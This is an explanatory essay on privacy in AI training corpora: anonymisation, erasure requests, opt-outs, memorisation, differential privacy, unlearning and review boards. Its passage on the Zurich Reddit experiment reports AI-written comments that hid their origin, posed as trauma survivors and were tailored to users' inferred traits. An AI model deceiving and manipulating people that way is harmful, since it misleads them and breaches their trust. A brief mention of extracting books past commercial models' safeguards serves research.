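- **No linkage.** In Inside Privacy's summary, nobody can link a record to one in another dataset that relates, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person.
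- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion that is both specific to one person and meaningful.

The last criterion needs the most explanation, since people can infer something about somebody from almost any data. "Green is a popular colour" allows the guess that Connor likes green, but the statement is still not data about Connor. To tell the difference, the EDPB produces the data twice, once with a person's records and once without them, and tries the same inference on both. If the inference works equally well without the person's records, it comes from knowledge about people in general. For example, one could infer from the forum's posts that a woman who takes the same drug but never visited the forum probably sleeps badly, and that inference does not need her data. The conclusion that a certain teacher stopped taking the drug in March 2011 fails the test because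 it cannot be drawn without her own posts.

The scrubbed forum fails all of them. Many members' histories are unique. While the forum is online, linking a post to its username takes seconds, because the corpus contains the posts word for word. Anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original thread with the username on it. Masking a name in the copy doesn't remove it from the original. The same problem applies to nearly every page in a scraped corpus.

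A company that fails a criterion can still argue that nobody is reasonably likely to identify anyone. The risk must be insignificant but need not be zero. The company may consider cost, time, available technology and who can reach the data, so its argument is stronger for a corpus on a secure server than for a published one. But the EDPB is cautious about arguments that nobody has a motive to identify people, and a contract that forbids re-identification can only supplement technical measures. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper, which Lermen and colleagues measured.

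Two further rules make it very hard to argue that a large corpus is anonymous. A re-identification technique counts as successful even if it works on only one person. If a company does not handle the personal and anonymous data in a dataset separately, it has to treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, so one recognisable forum member is enough to keep the corpus under the GDPR.

The EDPB does not count a lucky guess as identification. In one of its examples, someone uses staff data to infer salaries and gets one right but can't tell which. A company could not rely on that example against the attack Lermen and colleagues describe, even though most guesses about a billion pages would be wrong, because the attack's last step produces a confidence score that the attacker can use to decide which guesses to trust.

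The company should therefore assume that its scrubbed corpus is still personal data. The EDPB also tells organisations not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people in it can still be identified, which rules out many of the reassurances in privacy notices.

### What scrubbing costs

Some names, such as those of politicians, belong in a training corpus. Masking every name on the web would remove much of what a model could learn about history and the news.

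A list of people whose names are exempt from removal helps a little. To count celebrities in CommonPool, Hong and colleagues used a list of about 48,000 living people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. A developer could leave those names in. But a member of a regional parliament would not be on such a list, and a private person who shares a footballer's name would have her name left in too. Deciding by source works better. A developer could keep names that appear on politicians' sites, in encyclopedias and in newspapers, and remove those that appear on forums and family blogs. Newspapers remain a problem, since they also name crime victims and people later cleared by a court.

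Removing names also removes credit. Of the roughly 5,900 names that StarCoder's labellers marked, 3,105 were in licence notices, where programmers put their names so that others would know who wrote the code. The labellers marked these names separately, but the tagger was too poor at telling them apart from other names, so the project dropped the distinction. Many open-source licences require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name. Bloggers and photographers may also want credit for their work, so a privacy rule that strips their names may not benefit them.

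If software replaces the name of the accused in an account of an assault with a random realistic one, the account may implicate a real person who has that name. A plain marker such as "[NAME]" avoids this risk, though the text reads less naturally.

### What partial removal still achieves

Scrubbing is useful even though it can't make a corpus anonymous. Most people who might misuse a corpus will search for a name, an email address or a string that looks like a card number, rather than run a four-step matching procedure. Scrubbing defeats nearly all of those searches. A model can't reproduce a telephone number that software removed before training, though Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may memorise the leftover identifiers instead. If someone steals the corpus, a scrubbed copy exposes far fewer people to fraud.

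Scrubbing also helps a company legally, by showing that it kept only the data it needed. The Cologne court gave weight to the removal of names and telephone numbers when it allowed Meta's training. But scrubbing can't justify collecting data the company should have left alone. Similarly, a researcher who replaced names with codes would still have to explain to the review board why the study needed those people's records.

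In the invented corpus, the company needs to remove only constituents' details from the politician's site. On general forums, it should delete signature lines, give speakers new numbers in each thread, and run the tagger on a strict setting. It should do the same for the health forum, where it takes only posts whose authors agreed, and tell members plainly that someone who knows them could still recognise them.

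The blog is the hardest to anonymize. Software could remove the sister's name from every page but leave the sentence "my sister finally left him". The blogger's name is at the top of the site and he has one sister, so everyone who knows the family could still identify her, and the company has to leave that page out.

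## Handling withdrawal once a model has been trained

Suppose a woman on the invented health forum agreed, through the moderators, to let the company train on her 20 posts. A year later she starts a new job, worries that a colleague might recognise her, and asks the company to remove the posts. By then the company has trained a model on them and is selling access to it.

### Leaving a research study

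A consent form under the Common Rule has to tell people that they can stop at any time without penalty, but stopping doesn't necessarily remove their data. In 2010 guidance, OHRP, the federal research-protection office, said that researchers must stop collecting identifiable private information about anyone who withdraws. They may keep and analyse what they already have, provided the analysis stays within the plan the review board approved, or they may agree to destroy it. In drug trials, the Food and Drug Administration requires researchers to keep the data they collected before a patient left, because a trial would look safer than it was if patients who felt ill could have their results removed.

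A developer could fairly argue that, for most of what a model learns, training is a kind of analysis and the finished model is its result. If the woman's posts slightly changed what the model learned about how people generally describe fatigue, her position is much like that of one of 3,000 people behind a published average. The argument fails if the model can repeat her sentences, which an average can't do.

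Research participants also learn about these limits before they agree. The company could likewise have told forum members that it could remove their posts completely only before training began.

### When EU researchers may refuse to erase

EU law gives people who withdraw more protection than American research rules do. If a company relied on someone's consent and that person withdraws it, the company must erase their data when they ask, unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. If the company relied on legitimate interest instead, the person has to object first. According to the EDPB's research guidelines, a company that accepts the objection should, as a rule, also accept a request for erasure.

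The GDPR allows researchers to refuse requests to erase data used for scientific research, but only under certain conditions. They must show that using the data is strictly necessary and that erasing it would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. They must also adopt appropriate safeguards, consider each request individually, and warn people beforehand if refusals are likely.

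Refusing to delete someone's data is hard to justify in a study with many participants, because losing one person's data rarely does the research serious harm. It is easier to justify in a small study where each person's data matter a great deal, or in unfinished research on a trend over several years. In an example from the EDPB, an institute is studying the history of an open-source program, and a developer who has changed his first name asks it to delete an entry that lists him under the old one. The institute may refuse, because its research has to show who worked on the program at each point.

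The company could not use this exception, since its secret commercial training would probably not count as research. Even if it did, deleting 20 posts from a billion pages would make no difference to the result, and the case for refusing any one person gets weaker as the corpus grows. The exception depends on what deletion would do to the research, so it doesn't help a company that merely finds deletion difficult.

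The rule works least well for people with rare diseases. The EDPB says that having a rare disease can strengthen a person's objection, because they may be recognisable even after researchers replace their name with a code. But a study of a rare disease has few participants, so the researchers also have the best grounds for keeping that person's data.

### Following one request through every copy

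The woman's posts now exist in several places, and different people control them:

| Copy | Who controls it | What a deletion request can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Forum threads | Moderators | Removes her posts, but not replies that quote them |
| Public web archive from 2019 | The archive | May hide the pages or keep them out of later crawls; old files may remain |
| Raw files and backups | The company | Removes the posts now, and from backups as they expire |
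| Filtered and tokenised corpus | The company | Removes the posts, if the company can still find them |
| Corpora made from it | Partners and contractors | The company can pass on the request |
| Model weights | The company, and anyone with a copy | No reliable way to remove her data |

Finding the posts is hard because the company removed usernames before training and gave speakers new numbers in each thread. That protected her from strangers, but it also means the company can't look her up. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB (2026) notes that a company that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to keep extra information just to answer their requests. She can supply the information herself, for example by giving her username and sending the request from her forum account. The company can then match her posts to its files if it stored the page address with every document. Page addresses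 are easy to store during the crawl and nearly impossible to add later.

To find a forum member's writing, the company needs to search the corpus for her wording as well as for the forum's web addresses. If another site copied one of her posts, the software that removes duplicates may have kept that site's copy and dropped the forum's. Other members may also have quoted her.

The GDPR requires the company to tell everyone it gave her data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A partner who received the filtered corpus can then delete the posts. The archive copied the forum independently, so the woman has to write to it herself.

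The company also has to keep a record of her request, or its next crawl may collect the posts again from another site. It can store short fingerprints of the posts instead of their text, but this still leaves a small record about her after everything else is deleted.

### Opt-outs from The Stack

The best-documented scheme for individuals covers The Stack, the collection of public source code behind the StarCoder models. Programmers can check whether their code is in it with an online tool. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, they can request the removal of all their code or only particular items through the code-sharing site GitHub, where the project checks that they own it. The project records removals so that the code doesn't return in later versions, and requires the dataset's users to move to the newest version.

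The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, reports that only 44 people had opted out when the project processed StarCoder's data. The public queue later passed 1,700 requests. That is still tiny compared with the number of programmers whose code is in the collection, and we can't tell from it how many of the others had heard of the opt-out scheme.

BigCode planned to release a new version of The Stack every three months. Version 1.2 took account of opt-out requests up to 9 February 2023. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack*, version 1.3 removed code whose owners had opted out before 29 July 2026. Newer collections came out in between, but anyone who asked in March 2023 to have their code removed from the original had to wait more than three years for a version without it.

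Releasing a new version of a dataset doesn't remove the old one from use. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on Hugging Face, which hosts the collection, the user arborelia wrote that version 2.1 had dropped the complainant's code but the site still distributed version 2.0.1. The user also wrote that the project had trained StarCoder2 on the older version, despite its own rule about updating. This is one user's account, but any dataset published in versions can have the same problem.

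Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes the latest and much larger version, whose full corpus contains code from 224 million repositories, or programmers' project folders. These files may still contain passwords and email addresses, because the maintainers removed personal details only from the smaller training set. The maintainers apply opt-outs before each update, but another user has already copied the training set to a separate account, and their updates don't change that copy.

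### Opt-outs for images

Spawning, a company founded by artists, runs a site called Have I Been Trained?, where people can search a huge collection of image links used for AI training and mark pictures for exclusion. Stability AI agreed to leave out the marked pictures when it trained Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. By March 2023 Spawning had counted more than 80 million excluded works, partly because image platforms registered them in bulk.

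That is far more than programmers managed, which suggests that opt-outs increase when an organisation can file them for many people at once. The opt-outs did not affect earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on the pictures. Excluding one link also does not exclude the same picture at another address, a problem that came up in the CommonPool audit with copies of résumés on Pinterest's servers.

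### Removal requests to Common Crawl

The best evidence of what happens to old copies comes from published disputes over Common Crawl, the archive behind many training corpora, though these involve publishers rather than individuals. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and that November said it was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Two years later, an investigation by The Atlantic found many of the articles still there, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Danish publishers had learned in December 2024 that about half of their material was gone, yet none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016.

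In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), denies misleading anyone and explains that published archive files cannot be edited without breaking them. Common Crawl instead leaves a publisher's addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. A publisher that searches for its articles and finds none may wrongly conclude that they are no longer in the archive.

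The technical explanation is plausible, but the format was a choice. An archive that expected removal requests could replace a file with a new version and withdraw the old one. Doing this across many petabytes would be expensive, and people who had already downloaded the old file would still have it.

In September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of the legal requests it had received, because many users of the archive did not know about them. One entry covers more than 900 news websites, according to Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). A careful developer can use the registry to filter those sites out of an old copy of the archive. The registry didn't satisfy the publishers. A group of 20 wrote to Common Crawl in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), and a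 trade body sent a legal demand in June. The trade body said Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed a removal and then, after long delays, blamed the cost of technical problems.

These publishers have lawyers and know exactly which web addresses are theirs. The woman on the health forum has neither advantage and may never have heard of Common Crawl.

### What a model memorises

The last copy is in the model's weights, and how much it matters depends on what the model memorised and whether anyone can get the model to repeat that text, which researchers call extraction.

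*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research that found extractable memorisation rises with model size and with how often a passage appears in the corpus. Early researchers extracted hundreds of exact training passages, some containing rare, sensitive material, from a model they could only query. Among closely related languages, models tend to memorise more in those with less text. A health forum in a small language may therefore carry more risk than a similar one in English.

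Most of the woman's posts probably appear only once or twice in the training data, so the model is less likely to memorize them. A signature line that she repeated under every post is a greater risk than the posts, which is one reason to delete signatures before training.

### How researchers measure extraction

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for memorization, in which researchers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50. The result needs a comparison, because a capable model can guess the end of many ordinary sentences it has never seen.

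*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, with 5,000 similar passages written after the corpus was complete. Given a 50-token prompt, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guesswork. Exact 50-token continuations were rarer, at 0.74% and 0.04%, but each one was much stronger evidence of memorisation.

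They then studied whole books with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, comparing each book with a newer one by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works. On this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data.

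Memorised text can still be practically impossible to extract. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For some memorised passages, *p* was so small that extraction would take longer than the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, Cooper and colleagues could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if they allowed small differences.

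The company could run the same test on the forum by comparing the woman's posts with posts that members wrote after the crawl, which could not be in the corpus. If the model gave hers much higher probabilities, it probably memorised them. If it didn't, the company would have no evidence of memorisation but could not rule it out, because another prompt might still lead the model to reproduce the text.

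The standard test also measures the risk from an attacker who already has the first 50 tokens of a post and wants the rest. A more likely case is a colleague asking the model what a certain teacher has said about her illness. The model could answer with a paraphrase, which tests of exact wording would miss, so the company should also test it with questions of that kind.

### Removing duplicates

Most developers already remove repeated passages before training, so this remedy costs almost nothing extra, and the EDPB lists it among its possible safeguards.

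Deduplication is limited by how the software defines a duplicate. If it compares whole documents, a paragraph that ten members quoted in separate replies will remain in the data ten times. Comparing shorter runs of words catches more of these copies but also removes harmless phrases, such as the forum's standard welcome message. A large model may also memorise a striking passage that appears only once.

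### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one record can change the result of a calculation. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A small ε means the results look nearly the same with or without the record. The δ term allows a tiny chance that the limit fails.

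Suppose the forum's moderators want to know how many members have stopped taking a drug without telling their doctor. Each member flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who stopped says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. If a reader thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a particular member had stopped, seeing her "yes" would raise that estimate only to one in four. The moderators can still estimate the overall share, because if 40% say "yes", about 30% have stopped.

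Differentially private training limits how much any one passage can affect the model. At each step, the software calculates how each passage would change the model, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With ε at 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so if a model trained without a certain passage had a one-in-a-million chance of producing some output, including the passage could raise that chance to about 7.4 in a million. Google found no detectable memorisation in the 50-token test, but judged the model only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

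VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If it covered all of the woman's posts, it would solve much of the withdrawal problem, because the model would have been nearly the same without them and would have little of hers to delete. But her 20 posts might fall in 20 sequences, and the guarantee weakens quickly for a group of records. For three sequences, ε becomes 6, and the factor by which they could change the probability of an output rises from 7.4 to about 400. For 20, there is no effective guarantee.

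A developer can instead treat everything one person wrote as a single record. This requires more noise, and the developer has to know which posts came from the same person, information that scrubbing removes. Differential privacy therefore suits a small model trained on sensitive sources, such as one that answers questions about the forum's illness, better than a general-purpose model that has to compete on quality.

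### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. In one exact method, the developer plans ahead by dividing the corpus into, say, 100 parts, training a separate small model on each, and combining their answers. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on her posts. This works for simple prediction tasks, but 100 small language models are a poor substitute for one large one.

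Other methods adjust the finished model, typically by training it to do worse on the passages it should forget while keeping its performance on everything else. The result should behave like a model that never saw those passages, so the ideal test compares it with one retrained without them. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so researchers build small artificial test cases.

In TOFU, a 2024 test, Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, taught a model 20 questions and answers about each, and then tried to make it forget some of them. They could compare the result with a model that had never learned about those authors. None of the methods they tried made the model forget effectively. The same year, Zhang and colleagues found that models that seemed to have forgotten material still kept, on average, 21% of what they were meant to forget. That rose to 83% after the researchers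 stored the models' parameters less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run.

Besides repeating the original question, testers should therefore rephrase it, ask it in another language, compress the model, and train it briefly on related text to see whether the deleted material comes back. The comparison that Cooper and colleagues use for memorisation would also help. If the woman's posts still have much higher probabilities than similar unseen posts, unlearning has failed. A pass would show only that the test found no trace of them.

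The EDPB's draft says that if unlearning methods can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data, they may be an alternative to output filters or retraining. Until then, a company should not rely on an unlearning procedure to tell the woman that it has deleted her posts from its model.

### Output filters and the objection to them

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks or changes it if it contains forbidden content. The company could compare each answer with fingerprints of the woman's posts, which would stop exact copies but miss paraphrases and translations. It could also add a second model to flag health details about private individuals. This would catch more but would sometimes block answers to users asking about their own illnesses.

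Filtering by name is cruder. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A name filter for the woman would affect everyone who shares her name, and it would put that name on a list of people who want to be forgotten.

National Law Review's objection that filters leave the data in the weights also applies to the woman's posts. But disclosure is the harm most people would suffer. She asked for deletion because a colleague might find out about her illness, so if no user can get that information out of the model, she has most of what she wanted.

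Given the *Da Vinci Code* results, someone who objects to the data being in the weights would be concerned about 68.5% of the book, and someone who worries about disclosure about the 12.3% that an attacker could realistically extract.

The reply seems stronger for a person in the woman's position, as long as the company keeps the model on its own servers and keeps testing the filter, since filters do leak. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got varying amounts of text out of four commercial models despite their safeguards. The reply fails altogether once a company publishes its model's weights. It also does nothing for someone who objects to a company profiting from her words after she told it to stop.

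### Deletion at the next retraining

Developers replace their models regularly, and each time they train a new one, they can leave out the data of everyone who has asked to withdraw. The company can delete the woman's posts from the corpus at once and train the next model on what remains. This is the cheapest way to produce a model that was never trained on her posts.

Hypothetically, if the company sells each model for two years, a model trained on the posts could stay in use for up to two years after her request. Smaller models built from it may stay in use longer, because customers often adapt a model and then don't update it. The company should publish an end date for each model and apply it to the adapted versions it hosts.

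Text from the forum can also reach a new model through an old one, because developers often train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. If the old model had memorised a passage from the forum, the passage could reappear in that text and enter the new corpus without the forum's address. The company should therefore check generated text, as well as scraped pages, against its list of fingerprints.

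### What a developer can truthfully promise

The company could send the woman something like this, if it had done the work:

> We have deleted your 20 posts from our working files, and our last backup containing them expires on 30 June. We also removed eight replies in which other members quoted you. We have asked the one partner who received the data to delete it. We will not use your posts in any model whose training starts after today. Our current model was trained on them before you wrote to us, and we cannot remove what it learned. We tested whether it repeats your posts and found no sign that it does, but we cannot rule it out. We block answers that match your posts, and we will withdraw the model by next March. Other organisations may have copied the forum, and we cannot delete their copies.

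The company already knows each sentence is true or can check it. The shorter, more comforting statement "We have deleted all your data" would be false.

A developer that publishes its weights would have to drop the sentences about blocking answers and withdrawing the model, since it can't control the copies people have downloaded. It should therefore tell people, before they agree, that it can't take the model back.

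## Reviewing a corpus and controlling its reuse

So far the company has made every decision about the invented corpus on its own, from which sites to copy to what to tell the woman who withdrew. In research, a committee checks decisions like these before anyone collects data. But the committee's remit is narrower than many people assume, and it excludes much of what worries people about AI.

### What a review board may weigh

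Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, a board compares the risks to subjects with any benefits to them and with "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result". It considers only risks and benefits that come from the research itself, so in a drug trial it doesn't count the side effects of treatment the patients would receive anyway. The board should also leave aside the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy.

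Suppose a university team asked its board for permission to train a model on the invented health forum. The board could consider the risk that someone steals the raw files, or that a model the team releases reproduces a member's post. It could not consider the risk that a chatbot built with the team's method replaces the forum's volunteers. An insurer's use of the work is harder to classify. If the insurer questioned the released model about the forum's members, the board could fairly consider the harm, because it would come from the members' own posts. If the insurer copied the method to guess which of its customers were ill, that would be an application of the knowledge and outside the board's remit.

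Under the test, the value of the knowledge counts in a study's favour, but harm from applying that knowledge doesn't count against the study. A team could tell its board that better language models will help millions of patients, but the board could not weigh a member's reply that the models will also help fraudsters.

The restriction is sensible because boards are small committees with no special knowledge of politics or economics. If they could refuse a study because of what society might do with the answer, they could block research on crime, drugs or immigration whenever its likely findings were unwelcome. The restriction works as long as somebody else considers the wider effects, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. For a commercial language model, it is mostly the developer that considers them.

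### How ready boards are

Many boards feel poorly equipped to judge large datasets, even within this remit. In Zimmer and Chapman's 2019 survey, only 25% felt prepared to evaluate protocols that rely on big data, and 6% had adequate tools for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry also describes a 2008 survey in which 6% of boards had guidelines or checklists for internet research, and less than half considered such research a concern. By 2015, 93% agreed that online data raised distinct ethical issues, but only 55% considered their board well versed in how researchers collect it.

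These are people's opinions of their own boards, and the latest is seven years old. Some boards have surely improved since, but a corpus is also harder to review than a set of tweets. For example, a plan to use a health filter with 95% recall would sound careful, but a board member would have to do the arithmetic to see that the filter leaves a million health pages in the invented corpus.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

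Approval also does not always settle whether a study is ethical. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than a thousand comments without disclosing that they were AI-written, although the forum's rules required it. In some comments the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For one group of users, a second model guessed each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the comment could be tailored to them.

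The researchers told the moderators once the experiment was over, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. Many users were furious, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking them, since others could use AI in the same way to manipulate people. In their draft paper, they reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

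A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance and warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. After the complaint, the university warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

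The university's defence follows the same logic as the American test, and by that logic it isn't absurd, since no individual user is likely to have suffered much from reading a false story. But the users complained that they had come to talk to people, and that somebody had experimented on them in a place whose rules forbade it. That harm falls on the forum as a whole, so a test that adds up risks to individual subjects barely measures it.

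Scraping the invented health forum would be less intrusive, because a crawler doesn't argue with anyone. The guesses about users' personal traits are closer to AI practice, because the researchers based them on public posts. A company that sets up its own review can also learn from the committee's failure. Its reviewers need the power to refuse, any change of method has to come back to them, and someone should ask the community before the work starts.

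### Impact assessments and the Irish regulator

For AI developers, the nearest thing in EU law to a research protocol is the data protection impact assessment. According to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, an organisation must carry out this assessment itself, before starting the work, when its plans are likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment covers what the organisation will do with the data, why it needs to, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. Where appropriate, the organisation should also seek the views of the people concerned, which for the forum could mean the moderators.

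If a high risk remains after all the safeguards, the company must consult the regulator, which can forbid the work. But the company decides whether a high risk remains, so if it considers its own filters good enough, it has to show the assessment only if a regulator asks. By contrast, a researcher whose study needs review can't skip the board by concluding that the study is safe.

Regulators sometimes look at a company's work without waiting for a consultation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters most, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its supervision staff read companies' plans before launch under a voluntary scheme, separate from its formal inquiries. Between 2021 and 2025, it dealt with companies this way over about 180 AI products and services, including some from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Data Protection Commission,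 2026). AI makes up 25% of its dealings with companies, and generative AI accounts for 79% of that, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. Woollacott (2026) found in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the supervision staff's decisions involved openness, which seems to have been the most common subject. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as not alerting fraudsters to a detection system. The regulator told companies that no later explanation makes up for failing to inform people beforehand. It also objected to notices that are hard to find or that appear in features people don't use.

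Voluntary supervision can still stop a company's plan. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had intended to train models on private messages, which their AI agents could reach when users connected an email or messaging account. The people who had written to those users would probably never have known. The companies promised not to do this after the regulator objected, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). This is the regulator's own account and names no companies, but the commitment is specific enough to check.

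The companies listened partly because the regulator has stronger powers it could use. In 2024 it went to court under Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act for the first time, as Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* describes. The case concerned X, which was training its Grok model on European users' public posts and agreed to suspend the practice. That year the regulator also opened an inquiry into another company's model, partly over whether the company should have carried out an impact assessment.

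The hypothetical company could easily escape this kind of attention. If it has no office in the EU, it has no lead regulator there, and no official will hear of the crawl unless the company voluntarily discloses it or somebody complains.

### The EU's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, including copyright and data protection. Companies fill in a three-part template covering the model, its data sources, and how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source models are not exempt, and a company that can't recover details about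 an older model may leave gaps if it explains them.

Few companies were quick to publish summaries of their training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search had found five by 12 January. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three work, has kept counting. In early December its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need one and had none.

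The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to act on it. The best marks went mostly to small or publicly funded developers, including Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus, which has A grades for its first version. All the summaries it had graded from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness, and Microsoft's Phi-4 received an F. These grades reflect a demanding scale that the lab designed itself, and a company could dispute them. The omissions behind them are easier to verify:

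- No developer had named the websites its own crawler visited, although the template requires it.
- Most said they used Common Crawl without saying which of its dated releases.
- Some used wording such as "may use", which leaves it unclear whether the company did the thing or not.
- Several summaries were on pages that the lab came across only by accident.

This list comes from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026). Developers have issued dozens of summaries since then.

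A properly completed summary would help some people whose data is in the invented corpus. Under the template, the developer lists the largest tenth of the crawled domains, measured by how much content it took from each. The forum has about 1,000 times as many pages as the average site, so its members could find it on the list. The family blog would probably be too small to appear, so the blogger's sister would learn nothing from the list.

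Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that rules like these, in the EU and California, reveal something about a dataset's contents but don't reveal the practices and reasoning that produced it. The criticism is fair, because a list showing that the company took the forum wouldn't show whether anyone had discussed leaving it out, which is the first thing a review board would want to know.

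The summary is backed by enforcement powers. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. Companies that give incomplete or misleading answers face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the last step can be withdrawal of a model from the market. The Commission first used the powers that month, to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Personal data was not among the subjects mentioned. These powers apply after the developer has trained the model, when a decision about the forum is no longer easy to reverse.

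### Conference checklists and datasheets

Researchers who publish on AI also face checks from their own field. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) describes two. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, assesses submitted papers for ethical concerns, and the Association for Computational Linguistics gives authors a checklist that covers a paper's limitations and the treatment of people who label data. Reviewers can delay or reject a paper, but only after the team has collected the data and trained the model. These checks don't apply to companies that publish nothing.

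A datasheet accompanies a dataset and records where the data came from, how its makers cleaned it, what they intend it for and what is wrong with it. Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea, and it helps careful developers choose between datasets. But nobody has to approve a datasheet. The makers of CommonPool, the image collection in the audit of leftover identifiers, put their warning about sensitive data in its datasheet and released the collection anyway. A review board that read the same warning in a protocol would have asked what the team intended to do about it.

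The table sets these checks beside a review board that has authority over a university team.

| Check | Who checks? | When? | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | A committee with at least one outsider | Before the team collects data, and when the plan changes | Can refuse, suspend or end the study |
| Impact assessment | The company, and the regulator if the company reports a remaining high risk | Before the company uses the data | The regulator can forbid the work if it finds out about it |
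| Irish supervision | The regulator's staff | Usually before launch | None directly, but formal powers are available |
| EU public summary | The AI Office, plus outside critics | After training | Fines, and possibly withdrawal of the model |
| Conference checklist | Authors, then the conference's reviewers | After the work | Can reject the paper |
| Datasheet | Only its authors | On release | None |

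Data protection regulators have more legal power over a company than a review board has over a professor, but nothing prompts a company to submit its plan to them. A company could create its own review requirement by setting up a panel that must approve each corpus. Ungless and colleagues recommend that organisations have an ethics board for new products and research plans.

### Use agreements and controlled access

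A board's approval covers one project, so researchers who share sensitive data usually control its reuse through a use agreement. The person requesting the data names the project and the people who will work on it, and promises not to identify anyone, pass on the files or use them for anything else. The agreement normally sets a date for deleting the data, and a university official signs it so that the institution is liable as well as the researcher.

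Some archives also control access. At dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health's archive of genetic and health data, a committee compares each request with what participants agreed to. The most cautious arrangement is a secure processing environment, which the EDPB lists among its safeguards for research. Researchers analyse the data on machines the archive controls and take away only results its staff have checked.

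Agreements bind only the people who sign them, and breaches are hard to detect. They also can't make up for poor anonymisation, as the Harvard team's Facebook release showed. Training a model inside a secure environment is expensive, because a large model needs thousands of specialised chips in the same place as the data. The company could do it for a small model trained on the forum alone, but could hardly do it for a billion pages.

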